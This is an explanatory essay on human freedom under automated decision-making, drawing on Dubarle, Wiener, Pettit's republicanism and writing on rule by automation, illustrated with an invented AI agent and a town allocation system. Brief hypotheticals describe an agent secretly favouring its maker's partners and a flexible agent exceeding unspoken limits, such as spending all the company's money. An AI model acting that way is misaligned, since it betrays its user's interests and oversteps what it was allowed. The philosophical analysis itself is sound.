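# Human freedom when machines make decisions that satisfy everyone

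## The question, the terms and two example cases

Automated decision-making is the use of machines to make decisions that people would otherwise make themselves, such as which route to drive or how to allocate school places. The usual complaints are about errors, bias and decisions that nobody agreed to. A narrower question in political philosophy and the ethics of technology concerns cases without these problems. Suppose the machines decide well, the people affected have agreed to let them decide, and nobody is unhappy with the results. Are those people still free, and if so, what do they still need their freedom for?

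The supposition that the machine's decisions satisfy everyone is deliberately strong, because any mistakes would be enough to explain why people feel uneasy about the machine. Without mistakes, either the unease disappears or deciding for oneself has some value that good results do not provide.

### A governing machine in 1948

The worry is nearly as old as the electronic computer. On 28 December 1948 *Le Monde* published a review of *Cybernetics*, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener set out a science of control and communication in animals and machines. The reviewer was Dominique Dubarle (1907–1987), a Dominican friar and, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, a philosopher trained in mathematical logic. The book had come out only about two months earlier, on 22 October. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that the world then had almost no true computers,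 and France had none.

Dubarle's article, which Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints in full, describes how calculating machines could lead to automated government. Human affairs in the mass, such as markets and public opinion, seem to have some statistical regularity. A machine could therefore combine figures on production and trade with the average psychology of the population to predict the most probable course of events. Anti-aircraft predictors already did this for the paths of aeroplanes, and the prospect of chess-playing machines suggested that a machine could also find a favourable move. Since the mathematician John von Neumann had shown how to analyse games mathematically, government could become a game too, with the state as its best-informed player. Everyone else would then have to choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, and the state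 would not need violence to bring this about.

Dubarle thought the machine was still some way off because people react to results, and their reactions change the rules of the game during play. Pollsters had just learned this from Harry Truman's election. He could find only two conditions that would stabilize the game. Either the mass of players stays unaware enough for skilled players to exploit, or people have enough goodwill to leave their decisions to a privileged few. He feared a world state in which a "statistical happiness of the masses" required deliberate injustice.

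Either ignorance or goodwill could make a population content. Dubarle's horror comes partly from the ignorance in his scene and partly from the injustice he wrote into it. If the injustice and deceit were removed and people were still content and willing to defer, it would no longer be obvious what a clear-headed citizen would object to.

Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* but saw a different danger, that some people would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else, or would govern by techniques as narrow as if a machine had thought of them. He considered Dubarle's machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He also counted bureaus, armies and corporations as machines of flesh and blood.

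Wiener also complained that Americans had plenty of know-how but very little "know-what", a sense of what their purposes should be. He thought they would accept a machine's decisions without asking what principles they were based on. A machine that cannot learn will carry out a wish literally, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, where a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener thought people should let such a machine decide their conduct only after they had examined the rules it acts on and found its principles acceptable. He offered no comparable safeguard for machines that learn. Such machines will not necessarily decide as we would have, and he held that whoever hands them a choice stays responsible for it.

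If we suppose that the machine's decisions are good, we can set aside the monkey's paw worry that it will grant wishes in harmful ways. We still have to consider the people behind the machine and the demand to know its principles first.

### Ana and the town

Two invented cases make all this easier to handle.

Ana has a personal AI agent, a program that answers her questions and acts on her behalf. It picks one of five savings plans for her, chooses her doctor and writes her messages. She likes the results. She also has an override, the power to replace the agent's decision with her own.

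A town of 10,000 people lets a system allocate permits and school places. Every resident is satisfied. But only the operator can change the system, so a resident who came to want something different would have no way to make it change.

Ana and the residents are all satisfied, so if Ana is freer, something other than satisfaction has to make the difference. The override is the obvious candidate. But Ana's savings are mostly her own business, whereas somebody has to allocate a town's school places, and no resident ever had the power to do that alone. So the residents seem to lack some things that an ordinary town hall would not have given them either.

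### Satisfaction, consent and endorsement

"Everyone is happy with it" can refer to satisfaction, consent or endorsement. Satisfaction means viewing a decision's outcome favourably, whoever made the decision. Consent means giving someone or something else permission to decide, either before or during the arrangement. Endorsement means still approving of a decision or arrangement after learning how it came about and reflecting on it.

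Each can occur without the others. Suppose the town's council installed the system overnight and told nobody. The residents like their school places, but nobody asked their permission, and they cannot have reflected on a system they have never heard of. Or suppose Ana gave her agent full permission, but dislikes the savings plan it picked and disapproves of the whole arrangement once she learns that the agent favours its maker's business partners. She has then consented without being satisfied or endorsing the arrangement. Endorsement alone is more unusual. In a town where the system does not satisfy everyone, a father might learn that his daughter got her third-choice school. Nobody consulted him about the system and the result disappoints him, but he reads the rules, checks how they treated her application, and concludes that they are fair and that he would keep them.

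People who discuss the subject switch between these without noticing. Conn (2017) interviewed AI experts for the Future of Life Institute's *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, and two of them gave answers that sound alike. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, said that people accept machine decisions as long as they are good ones, meaning those we would make if we were smart enough and had the data and time. This is a test of results. The psychologist Joshua Greene said that whatever machines decide, we want to have chosen to let them decide it, which is a test of consent. Ana's arrangement passes both tests. The town's passes Yampolskiy's, but whether it passes Greene's depends on how the town came to use the system.

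Philosophers disagree about what consent is. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, lists open questions, including how informed, free and competent the person must be, and whether a mental attitude is enough without outward behaviour. Goodin (2024), in *Consent as an act of commitment*, argues that consent is a pair of acts, one inner and one outward, each of which commits the person. If Goodin is right, being content is not consent, because it is not an act. Even if consent is a state of mind, it would have to be a willingness to let the system decide, which is different from being pleased with what it decided.

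The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to be cautious about defending the town on the grounds that its residents would have agreed if asked. Appeals to hypothetical consent work for an unconscious casualty, who would have agreed to treatment had she been able. But saying that fully rational people would agree, or that real people would have agreed if pressed, is a way of arguing that the arrangement is best or acceptable, and the consent adds nothing to that argument. Unlike the casualty, the residents are awake and could be asked.

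Endorsement is a stricter standard than satisfaction, but it too can be a product of upbringing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* gives the example of a woman whose society raised her to believe that women should be subordinate to men. She reflects on her life, judges it good and approves of her own submissiveness. We could require her to examine the values behind her approval as well, but she would need further values to do that, and those would need examining in turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the usual response to this regress, which is to put conditions on the reflection instead of adding more layers. For example, the reflection must be free of distorting influences or have the right sort of history. For this reason, endorsement must survive *informed* reflection on *how the arrangement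 came about*.

### Agency, autonomy and freedom

The meanings of these three words overlap confusingly in writing about technology. *Design for Human Autonomy* (Van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025) treats agency, freedom and responsibility as different conceptions of autonomy, and notes that some ethics guidelines call autonomy "agency". It also reports that researchers disagree about manipulation. Some hold that manipulative technology undermines autonomy by steering people towards ends they have not chosen, while others hold that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. Until the terms are defined, it is hard to tell how much of this disagreement is real.

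Agency is the capacity to form intentions and act on them with effect. On the standard conception, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* presents it, intention makes an event an action. Someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar does both things, but only the first intentionally. If Ana tells her AI agent to deal with her messages and it sends condolences to a friend, giving the instruction is her intentional action. It is much less clear whether sending the condolences is hers too, particularly if she has not heard that anyone died.

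Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, roughly, that freedom concerns the ability to act without constraint (and, on some views, with enough resources to succeed), while autonomy concerns whether the desires that move a person are authentically hers. If an agent picks the savings plan that Ana's own values favour, she exercises less agency but may keep her autonomy. If the agent had quietly reshaped what she wants from a savings plan, it would threaten her autonomy even if she then picked the plan herself. Freedom is the most contested of the three terms, since theorists disagree over whether being free requires that a person's wants are met, that her options are unobstructed, or that nobody has uncontrolled power over those options.

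### Four degrees of handing over

Delegation means handing a decision to another, and it is revocable if the person can take the decision back without unacceptable difficulty or loss. "Letting the machine decide" covers delegation and much else. In Ana's case, the machine could have any of four degrees of control over her savings.

| Degree | What happens | What Ana can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The agent ranks the five plans and Ana picks one | Ignore the ranking |
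| Revocable delegation | The agent picks a plan | Override the pick, or take the task back |
| Standing rule | Ana once told the agent to move her money to whichever plan has the lowest fees, and it does so without asking | Change the rule, though she takes no part in single decisions |
| Irrevocable handover | The agent picks, now and in future | Nothing that affects the pick |

The town belongs on two rows of the table. The system is a standing rule for the operator but close to an irrevocable handover for the residents, unless moving to another town counts as an acceptable way to opt out.

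People now delegate different kinds of decisions to machines, as well as more of them. In 2017 Conn assumed that most people let Google Maps choose their route, and asked whether they would let the car choose the destination. Yampolskiy told her that machines already made over 85% of stock trades. Choosing routes and trading stocks are narrow jobs. In March 2025 *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, by the ethicist Brian Patrick Green, listed AI's roles as conversation partner, writer, adviser, data processor, agent and driver, which cover most of what Ana's agent does for her. With these broader jobs, it is harder to delegate some decisions and keep the rest. Greene compared this to telling an employee to solve a problem, when nobody adds that he should not murder anyone or spend all the company's money on it. A flexible machine must follow those unspoken limits too, and Greene asked how anyone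 could delegate something to it without delegating everything.

Revocable delegation can also become irrevocable without anyone deciding that it should. Green argues that people who hand over a task lose the ability to do it, and that where the machine does what no human could, they depend on it from the start. In the end they choose only their goals and have no means of reaching them unaided. Ana would still formally have her override, but it would be of little use to her if she could no longer compare savings plans. People also pay less attention as the machine improves. John Havens, who led an ethics initiative at the engineering body IEEE, pointed Conn to research showing that people stop watching a system that rarely fails and then struggle to refocus when it does.

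Green adds that choosing such dependence voluntarily does not excuse it, any more than it would excuse selling oneself into slavery. This claim is much stronger than the one about skill, and it is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* observes that an agent has to treat her own judgment as authoritative even when she judges only that she should follow someone else's command. On that view, Ana governs herself at the moment she hands over her decisions, but it is unclear whether she still does ten years later. The entry also warns that if philosophers deny that anyone who freely chooses to live under another's authority can be autonomous, they risk reserving the word for ways of life they happen to approve of. The reply is that a purely procedural test, which looks only at how a person came to choose, misses why autonomy matters to people.

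### What each kind of evidence can establish

The question involves a matter of value and several matters of fact, so no single method will settle it. Philosophical argument can show what follows from a definition. If freedom is nothing more than getting what you want, the town's residents are free, and anyone who disagrees has to reject the definition. But the argument cannot make anyone accept that definition. Thought experiments can help people decide whether to accept it, because their author can keep everyone equally satisfied, remove Ana's override and see whether people's judgements about freedom change. However, readers may not believe the scenario as described, and someone who feels uneasy about a flawless machine may be reacting to a doubt that it is flawless.

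Formal measures of freedom assign it a number, and the simplest one counts the options a person has. If Ana could choose from five savings plans and now has only one, she has lost four options by this measure, even if the remaining plan is the one she would have picked. Whether that loss matters depends on the axioms behind the measure, which need to be defended by argument.

Researchers can use experiments to test whether people will give up money to keep a decision, and to separate a taste for control from a belief that one would choose better. But they usually observe people for about an hour rather than for decades, and a finding that people want control does not show that they are right to want it. Surveys and records of use cover more of ordinary life. They measure satisfaction well, but they measure endorsement only if someone explains to people how the arrangement works before asking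 what they think of it. A poll of the town would find 10,000 satisfied residents whether or not the operator's unused power makes them unfree.

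## Whether getting what you want is enough to make you free

If getting what you want were enough to make you free, a poll showing that 10,000 residents were satisfied would also show that they were free. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held something close to this view, and it is the natural starting point for arguing that the residents have lost nothing. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) compares it with two rivals, one from Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century historian of ideas, and the other known as the republican view. The republican view goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party of that name. Its best-known living defender is Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton.

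### Three theories of a free choice

All three are theories of social freedom, so they leave aside free will and weakness of will. In all three, a choice is a set of options, of which the person can take only one. Her freedom in that choice is reduced only by obstacles that are outside her and not subject to her own will. On all three theories, an obstacle can reduce her freedom even if it is morally justified, and even if she welcomes it.

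Hobbes and Berlin disagree about which obstacles make a person less free. Hobbes counted an obstacle only if it prevents her from taking the option she prefers, whether the obstacle is a landslide or a jailer. Berlin counted only obstacles that other people impose, but he included those affecting options she has no wish to take. These obstacles don't have to make an option impossible. If someone attaches a fine to an option or lies about it, the person no longer has the choice she had before.

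Republicans agree with Berlin that every option matters, but they think a choice is unfree if another person or body can interfere with any of its options more or less at will, even if it doesn't interfere. Pettit calls this power standby control when its holder keeps it in reserve. For republicans, being subject to such a power is domination, so they define freedom as non-domination, whereas Berlin defined it as non-interference.

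Small changes to Ana's savings arrangement are enough to separate the theories.

| Arrangement | Hobbes | Berlin | Republican view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana can override her AI agent, and nobody else can remove the override | Free | Free | Free |
| The company behind the agent has made its picks final, but it always picks the plan Ana wants | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| The company lets Ana switch plans whenever she asks, but could refuse | Free | Free | Unfree |
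| The town's operator runs a system that satisfies every resident | Free | Depends on whether he would turn down a request for a change | Unfree |

In the last three rows, other people have power over the choice, either the company or the operator. Whether a machine with no will of its own could have such power is a separate question.

Pettit accepts that no town could let every parent take any school place. He thinks the choices a free person must have are ones that everybody can exercise at the same time. So the residents' complaint has to be that the operator holds all the power over the rules for allocating places, not that they cannot take whichever place they like.

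Pettit, like Hobbes, can take illness and ignorance seriously as obstacles, even though nobody imposes them. He argues that we can ask who controls a person's choice only if she is capable of making it. If she cannot take an option at all, the question of whether she is free in that choice does not yet arise. Suppose Ana has lost the skill of comparing savings plans, as Green feared people would. She could still switch plans, though without knowing which was better, and nobody would have taken control of her choice. Pettit would still be concerned, since he thinks a free society has to provide education, retraining and reliable information so that people can make use of their liberties.

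### The prisoner who comes to like prison

On the Hobbesian theory, a person is free as long as nothing blocks the option he prefers. Berlin argues against this with the example of a man in a locked cell. The man wants to leave, so he is unfree. He then teaches himself to value the quiet and the regular meals until he prefers to stay. The theory implies that he is now free, although the door is still locked. But a man cannot free himself from prison by coming to like it, so freedom must also depend on the options he does not prefer.

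Pettit calls this objection devastating. A determined Hobbesian could still accept the conclusion and say that the contented prisoner is free. But then freedom would give us no reason to unlock a prisoner's cell as long as the prisoner was content. Changing people's wants would be as good a way of freeing them as changing their circumstances, and a government could choose whichever was cheaper.

Applied to the town, the argument shows that the residents' satisfaction does not settle whether they are free. It gives no reason to think that anyone has tampered with their tastes, which would be a separate problem. A man who had wanted a quiet life in one room since childhood would be just as locked in as the man who talked himself into wanting it.

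Once every option counts toward freedom, even a gift can reduce it, as Pettit argues in a footnote. Suppose someone offers Ana a bonus for choosing a certain plan. If she can refuse the bonus, she still has the option of the plan without it and gains the option of the plan with it. If she cannot refuse it, the plan with the bonus replaces the plan without it, just as a compulsory fee would have replaced it with something worse. Pettit holds that this reduces her freedom, however welcome the bonus is. The loss is easy to miss because few people would have wanted the option that disappeared. A town that enrols every child in free music lessons, with no way of declining, may please all the parents, but it also removes the option of keeping the afternoon free.

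### The doorkeeper and the kindly master

Berlin compared the options in a choice to doors. On what he called the negative view of liberty, freedom depends on how many doors are open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains that on the positive view, freedom has more to do with going through the right doors for the right reasons. Pettit argues that freedom also depends on whether there is a doorkeeper with the power to close them.

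Suppose every door in front of you is open, but a doorkeeper can shut any of them whenever he likes. He has never shut one. On Berlin's theory you are free, since nobody is interfering with you. But you get through any door only because the doorkeeper lets you, and you could do nothing if he changed his mind. Pettit concludes that the doorkeeper is ultimately in charge of your choice, so freedom requires both that the doors are open and that nobody is in a position to shut them. He suspects that Berlin might have agreed, because Berlin once wrote that a free person needs some room in which he is legally accountable to no one.

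The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who gets better at reading his master's moods and staying on his good side, and so suffers less interference over the years. If freedom is non-interference, he is becoming freer. But like Berlin's prisoner, who adapted his wants to the prison, the slave has adapted his behaviour to his master without changing what confines him. Anyone who finds it absurd to say the prisoner freed himself therefore has some reason to doubt that the slave is becoming freer.

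In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, an interview with Mounk, Pettit describes Roman writers' favourite case, a master so gentle and gullible that his slave can outwit him and do almost whatever he wants. The Romans still considered the slave unfree, because he depended on his master's permission. Pettit sees a milder version of this relationship wherever an employer can dismiss people at will but happens to be indulgent.

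The closest case to the town is the encyclopedia entry's example of a colony under an empire that has complete authority over it but rarely uses it. The colonists revolt and win, and their new government passes more laws than the empire ever did. If freedom is non-interference, independence has made them less free. The chemist and political writer Joseph Priestley rejected that way of measuring freedom in 1769, when he argued that a British Parliament able to take one penny from the American colonists could also take their last. The town is much like the colony before the revolt. If the residents ran the system themselves, they would probably get more meetings, more rules and worse school places.

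Slavery is a poor test of the theory, though, because so much is wrong with it. People may object to the kindly master for reasons that have little to do with his unused power. Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 book Pettit criticizes in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), thinks the real complaint is about rank, since nobody should have to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy. On his account, one person is inferior to another only if the stronger one uses or endorses the power, or the weaker one submits to it. A resident who has never heard of the operator would not be his inferior in this sense, whereas Pettit would still say that the operator dominates her. Pettit replies that someone in servitude surely complains first of being at the master's mercy, and only then of ranking below him. That seems right about slaves, but it is less obvious that the residents have either complaint,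 so the argument cannot rest on slavery alone.

### The key to the drinks cupboard

Pettit argues that someone can restrict a person without making her unfree, provided she controls his power over her. If every restriction made her unfree, she could never delegate anything without losing freedom. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return it without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. That evening she pleads and he refuses. Bob is interfering with her, since she wants a drink and he is the reason she cannot have one. But he is acting on her instructions, and she can get the key back by giving notice and waiting a day.

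Revocable delegation can work in the same way. When Ana's agent moves her savings under a rule she gave it, it closes some options to her, but does so under her control. Her override does not have to be instant. She might ask the agent to wait a day before acting on any order to sell everything, because she knows she panics. As long as she set the delay and can remove it, waiting does not make her less free.

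This depends on Bob having to give the key back. If he could keep it and returns it only because he is a good friend, he is another kindly doorkeeper. Ana would be in the same position if the company behind her agent could remove her override in a software update, because she would have it only as long as the company wanted her to. On the republican view, something other than the company's goodwill has to keep the override working, such as a law or a rival service she could easily move to.

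Ana's agreement at the start is not enough either. Pettit told Mounk that signing a contract, perhaps five years ago, does not make it acceptable for one party to have a dominating power over the other. In the cupboard example, if Andrea had told Bob never to return the key, she would have consented just as freely, but she would have had no control from then on over what he did with it.

### Whether only the probability matters

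The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that republicans have not discovered a separate kind of freedom. The objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says may go back to William Paley in 1785, is that "non-domination" is an obscure name for being secure against interference. Carter still accepts that the kindly master's slave is less free than other people. *Freedom and Actual Interference* quotes him as saying that dominated people can count as less free even if nobody interferes with them, because they are more likely to suffer constraints in future. A kind master may lose his temper, and if he goes bankrupt or dies, the next one may be cruel.

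The probability view explains much of what the republican examples seem to show without treating an unused power as a loss in itself. But it also implies that the loss shrinks as the holder of the power becomes less likely to use it. Suppose the company behind Ana's agent could close four of her five savings plans. If there is a 50% chance that it will do so this year, she has on average three plans open. If the chance is 1%, the average is 4.96, and she has lost almost nothing. A 1% chance each year still adds up to about 26% over thirty years. But if the company were reliably benign for her whole life, she would have very little to complain about on this view.

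The slave who learns to flatter his master really has made interference less likely, but Carter and Kramer can still identify a loss of freedom on their probability view by looking at combinations of options. They count only prevention as a loss of freedom, and Pettit reports that defenders of this position point out that a penalty prevents people from both taking an option and escaping the penalty. A fine for speaking, for example, prevents you from speaking and keeping your money. Similarly, the slave cannot both speak his mind and stay in favour. The town's residents do not lose freedom in this way, because they get good school places whatever they say about the system, so the argument from flattery does not help to show that they are unfree.

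Republicans reply that we can make interference unlikely either by improving the master's character, as the old advice books for princes tried to do, or by reducing his power. However good his character becomes, he is still a master. Carter could agree that reducing his power is the better policy, because laws are usually more reliable than kindness. The two sides disagree only when kindness is as reliable as law.

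In each of two imaginary towns, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the operator will rig the school places. In the first town he could rig them whenever he liked, but he has no wish to. In the second he might well wish to, but the residents would find out and stop him. The residents of both towns are equally free on the probability view, but those in the first town are unfree on the republican view. This comparison hardly matters with human rulers, because no ruler is so reliable. But if we suppose that a machine and the people who run it will always decide well, the people subject to their decisions are in the same position as the residents of the first town.

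Pettit argues that being under someone's power gives you reason for concern however unlikely they are to use it, though he grants that you would worry more as the likelihood rose. This shows where the disagreement lies, but it will not persuade someone who has no complaint against the operator in the first town. The republican's best reply is that if residents lost their school places, those in the second town could insist on getting them back, while those in the first could only ask.

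Republicans also have reason not to dismiss non-interference. The encyclopedia entry describes a community that regulates every detail of its members' lives, but always by known rules and proper procedures. Nobody there has arbitrary power over anyone else, yet hardly anyone would want to live there. Many republicans respond by treating non-interference as a further good, though they disagree about how much it matters. So even if the residents took control of their town, they could still vote for rules that severely restricted their lives.

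### Whether anyone could be free of domination

Some critics say that if an unused power is enough to make people unfree, then nobody could ever be free. Your neighbours could always band together and lock you in your house. On the republican view, that power makes you unfree even though they have no plan to use it. Kolodny, following the political theorist Thomas Simpson, concludes that non-domination is impossible.

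Pettit answers that if an existing person or group could interfere with you, you are under their power now. A group that could interfere but does not exist yet should concern you only to the extent that it is likely to form. Your neighbours are not yet a group that can act together. Pettit contrasts them with a café full of hostile racists. They dominate a customer who walks in if each of them knows that the others would back him up in taunting her or ordering her out, even if they all stay silent.

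The answer works, but it makes domination depend on what the powerful know, which Pettit accepts. In his view, someone who is unaware that he has the means to interfere does not have a power of interference. An operator who has never discovered that he can rewrite the school allocations therefore does not dominate the town, but he begins to dominate it as soon as he finds out. Kolodny objects that people are likely to discover powers of this kind, and Pettit replies that this only makes future domination likely. That is consistent, although the residents might be surprised that their freedom depended on the operator's ignorance.

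The distinction does not help with a power that already exists and that its holder knows about. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined an ex-Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order through the 1990s as a hobby. Gaus had never heard of the general, who never thought of firing. Gaus found it absurd that, on the republican view, he became freer when the general gave up the missiles. Some republicans answer that domination requires a social relationship, and that the general had none with Gaus. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* (2021) rejects this answer and accepts that the general made people less free. It argues that the case exposes a real failure, since no institution was monitoring the missiles or had any hold over the general. This is a better argument for taking the missiles away than for saying that they made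 Gaus less free, since he could agree that they should have been taken away but say that the reason was safety.

Pettit also asks for less than the critics suppose. His main concern is the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as managing one's own affairs and communicating with others. People need enough protection in these choices to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. They do not need protection against every trivial penalty, and social norms can sometimes restrain the powerful well enough without a law. By this standard, Ana's savings, doctor and messages probably matter, but a navigation app that offers only the ring road probably does not.

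The hardest version of the charge is about government. Somebody has to make rules for 10,000 people, and whoever does will have power over them. McBride (2015), in *Freedom as non-domination*, explains why Pettit cannot simply require the rulers to be good. Pettit once held that interference was acceptable if something forced it to track the interests of the people affected. If tracking their interests were enough, a benevolent dictatorship would be acceptable, and so would the town's system. Pettit has since emphasized that the interference must be forced to track those interests, and he now defines domination as exposure to uncontrolled interference.

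Kolodny doubts that anyone could have control of this kind over a state, since each citizen would have to turn the state's commands into commands that she gives herself. Pettit agrees that this is impossible, because citizens disagree about what the state should do, so he asks instead that they share control of it equally. This includes elections, legal limits on what officials may do, and ways to challenge officials in the courts, the press and the streets. In the town, that might mean publishing the allocation rules, hearing appeals from parents and letting residents dismiss the operator. Pettit's test is whether a parent who gets a bad result could put it down to tough luck, and need not suspect that someone hostile or indifferent to her was in charge.

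A share of control gives a resident much less power than Andrea has over Bob. Andrea can get her key back by giving notice, while a resident who wants different rules for school places has to persuade thousands of other people, and may fail. But the resident would have had no more power than that under an ordinary town hall. The present system has taken away the power the residents had together, and letting them override a single child's school place would not give it back.

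## Whether a machine with no will of its own can dominate people

On the republican view, the residents are unfree because the operator could change their school places whenever he liked. Suppose the town dismisses him and lets the software run by itself. The software has no temper, no friends among the parents and no plans of its own. If domination means depending on somebody's uncontrolled will, replacing the operator with the software seems to have ended it.

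### The case for automated rule

In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that republicans should welcome machines with no will of their own in government. They use "rule by automation" to mean anything that replaces human discretion in administering, enforcing or adjudicating the law, from a camera that fines drivers for running a red light to a program that decides who gets parole.

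Sparks and Jayaram start from Pettit's requirement that a dominator must be an agent who can interfere intentionally. Laws reduce domination by limiting what officials can do, but an official has to decide whether a vague rule fits a case and sometimes how heavy the penalty should be. To that extent, the citizen still depends on what the official wants. A machine that applies the rule directly removes the official from the decision. Sparks and Jayaram say that the machine has no will to impose, that it treats like cases alike, that nobody needs to flatter it, and that people can plan around its rules if those rules are open.

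Pettit does not think every official with some discretion dominates people. Sparks and Jayaram find four conditions in his work that together rule out domination. First, people must be able to contest the decision, and abuses must be punishable. Second, people must have good reason, by local standards, to trust the official. Third, citizens must have equal influence over the laws that constrain the official. Fourth, those laws must rest on reasons that everyone could accept, or at least see as relevant. If all four hold, a bad decision counts as tough luck.

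Sparks and Jayaram use police searches to test the conditions. Suppose a democratic society lets officers search anyone they reasonably suspect, for reasons everyone accepts, and gives people a way to complain afterwards. Because "reasonable suspicion" is vague, the authorities will often defer to the officer's judgement. Sparks and Jayaram think ordinary citizens are still dominated in a sense, even if people trust the police, and they suspect that anyone who has been searched this way will agree.

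Pettit can answer that if the people who hear complaints usually defer to the officer, nobody can really contest a search, so the example fails his first condition. But then his conditions are hard to meet in practice, as Sparks and Jayaram also claim, particularly where the public has to trust the police. They expect Pettit to say that somebody has to apply the law, so a free society must be able to allow some discretion. They reply that a machine can now apply it.

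How far a program can replace human discretion depends on the rule it applies. A program that assigns school places can apply "siblings first, then whoever lives nearest" without using judgement. But before it can apply "send each child where she will do best", somebody has to decide what doing best means, and that person exercises the discretion in advance.

### Whose will the system carries

Officials who lose their power over individual cases may therefore regain it by choosing or designing the system. Sparks and Jayaram compare this to a government that uses laws as instruments of its own power. They think even this is better than letting officials decide case by case, and they quote the republican theorist Frank Lovett, who points out that public rules at least let people know where they stand. People who follow the rules no longer have to curry favour with the powerful. The rule still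 reflects somebody's will, but that person does not decide each case separately.

Most republicans would want more than that, as Sparks and Jayaram admit. They give the example of a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. Citizens did not choose the bank's officers, customers cannot contest the decisions, and the criteria serve the bank, so the algorithm carries out the bankers' will. A public system could avoid this if the people's representatives introduced it, citizens could contest its decisions, and it gave weight only to factors everyone could accept.

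Pettit already accepts a human official under nearly these conditions. Democratic control therefore provides most of the protection against domination, and the machine only removes whatever discretion the official would otherwise keep. That may still matter a great deal to someone whom the police keep searching, but it does little for the town as it stands, which has no democratic control.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers the same issue for the limits that developers build into AI systems. If those limits coerce users, the AI is only the means of coercion, and indirect coercion is still coercion. But anyone who wants democratic control for this reason must also show that the coercion is unjustified, that a democratic procedure could justify it, and that leaving the decision to experts could not.

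*Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025), a doctoral dissertation from Delft, argues that the people who develop and deploy AI systems in sectors such as healthcare and public administration dominate those affected by them. This is because the developers make decisions that everyone else has to live with, and the systems are often too opaque for anyone to tell who is responsible for a result. Economic and legal structures also strengthen the developers and make it hard for others to challenge them. Maas concludes that making a system easier to explain, or holding voluntary consultations, will not be enough. A perfect explanation of why Ana's agent picked a savings plan would help her understand the company's power over her, but would not reduce it.

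Gig work, in which an app hands out single jobs to drivers and couriers, shows a strength and a weakness in the case for automation. A driver who depends on a human dispatcher has reason to stay on good terms with him. An app cannot take a dislike to her, so in that respect she is better off. But Lovett's advantage came from knowing the rules and from their staying the same from case to case. If the company keeps its formula secret and can change it overnight, she doesn't know where she stands and has nobody to ask. The philosopher Seth Lazar says in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) that software for managing workers can make their lives intolerable, and that people whom a platform excludes may lose access to a vital market.

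Maas cites the economist Yanis Varoufakis, who compares people who work through platforms, such as Uber drivers, to medieval serfs serving an overlord. The comparison goes too far if a driver can earn as much through a rival app. If she can't, the company has power over her livelihood, however polite its software is.

### Domination without a dominator

Sparks and Jayaram also assume that domination needs somebody to do it, and some republicans disagree. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, whom Sparks and Jayaram quote, imagines a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower anyone there, but Gädeke says this capacity to interfere does not mean he dominates the men. If he attacked one of them, he would face an effective punishment, so his strength does not give him a superior standing. The women lack that protection whether or not a mugger ever walks into the park, and Gädeke calls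 their position systemic domination.

If she is right, taking the will out of government does not prevent domination. A formula that put the children of a lower caste last would dominate them even if a machine applied it without malice.

Sparks and Jayaram reply that if equal standing is what matters, automation can promote it too. A machine never interprets a rule in bad faith, because it has no ends of its own to serve, and its designers can restrict it to acceptable factors more reliably than they could restrict a clerk. They also borrow from Kolodny, who saw an advantage in laws inherited from the past because the dead cannot be anybody's social superiors, and they apply the same reasoning to machines.

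This shows that a machine could apply fair rules fairly. Gädeke is concerned with unfair rules, and with those a machine may be worse than a clerk, because a parent can sometimes persuade a clerk not to enforce them.

The people at the bottom of such a system may also be unfree even if nothing dominates them. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, describe a voter who uses a wheelchair and whose polling station has stairs but no ramp. Nobody can forbid this person to vote, but the person is not free to do it. Rubel, Castro and Pham conclude that freedom requires both non-domination and an adequate degree of agency and autonomy. On that account, we can object to the caste formula without first deciding whether a formula can dominate people.

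The town's system is less objectionable on Gädeke's view than on Pettit's. It does not rank any resident below another, and once the operator has gone, nobody ranks above the residents either. Kolodny noted that a lottery gives everyone equal influence because nobody has any, and the 10,000 residents are equal in the same way, since none of them has a say over school places.

### Having someone to blame

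Sparks and Jayaram expect that anyone who imagined being sentenced to prison by a machine would feel profoundly uneasy, even if the sentence were perfectly just. They look for the reason in the relationship between people and those who judge them. A judge who might one day be tried herself has a reason to be careful, though few judges are ever tried. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, whom they discuss, think it is enough that the judge and the person being judged *could* have been in each other's roles, because then both can see the judgment as something the community imposes on itself. Sparks and Jayaram object that a society might choose its lifetime rulers at random in childhood. Anyone could have become a ruler, but it would be hard to see the rulers' decisions as democratic.

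One suggestion is that people can blame an official in a way they can't blame a machine. An official who judges us will feel our judgment of her. A parent can resent the clerk who turned her daughter down, and the clerk may look at the file again because of it. The parent can criticize an allocation program, but it makes no sense to resent it. She could blame the program's designer, but he can often truthfully say that he did not foresee her case.

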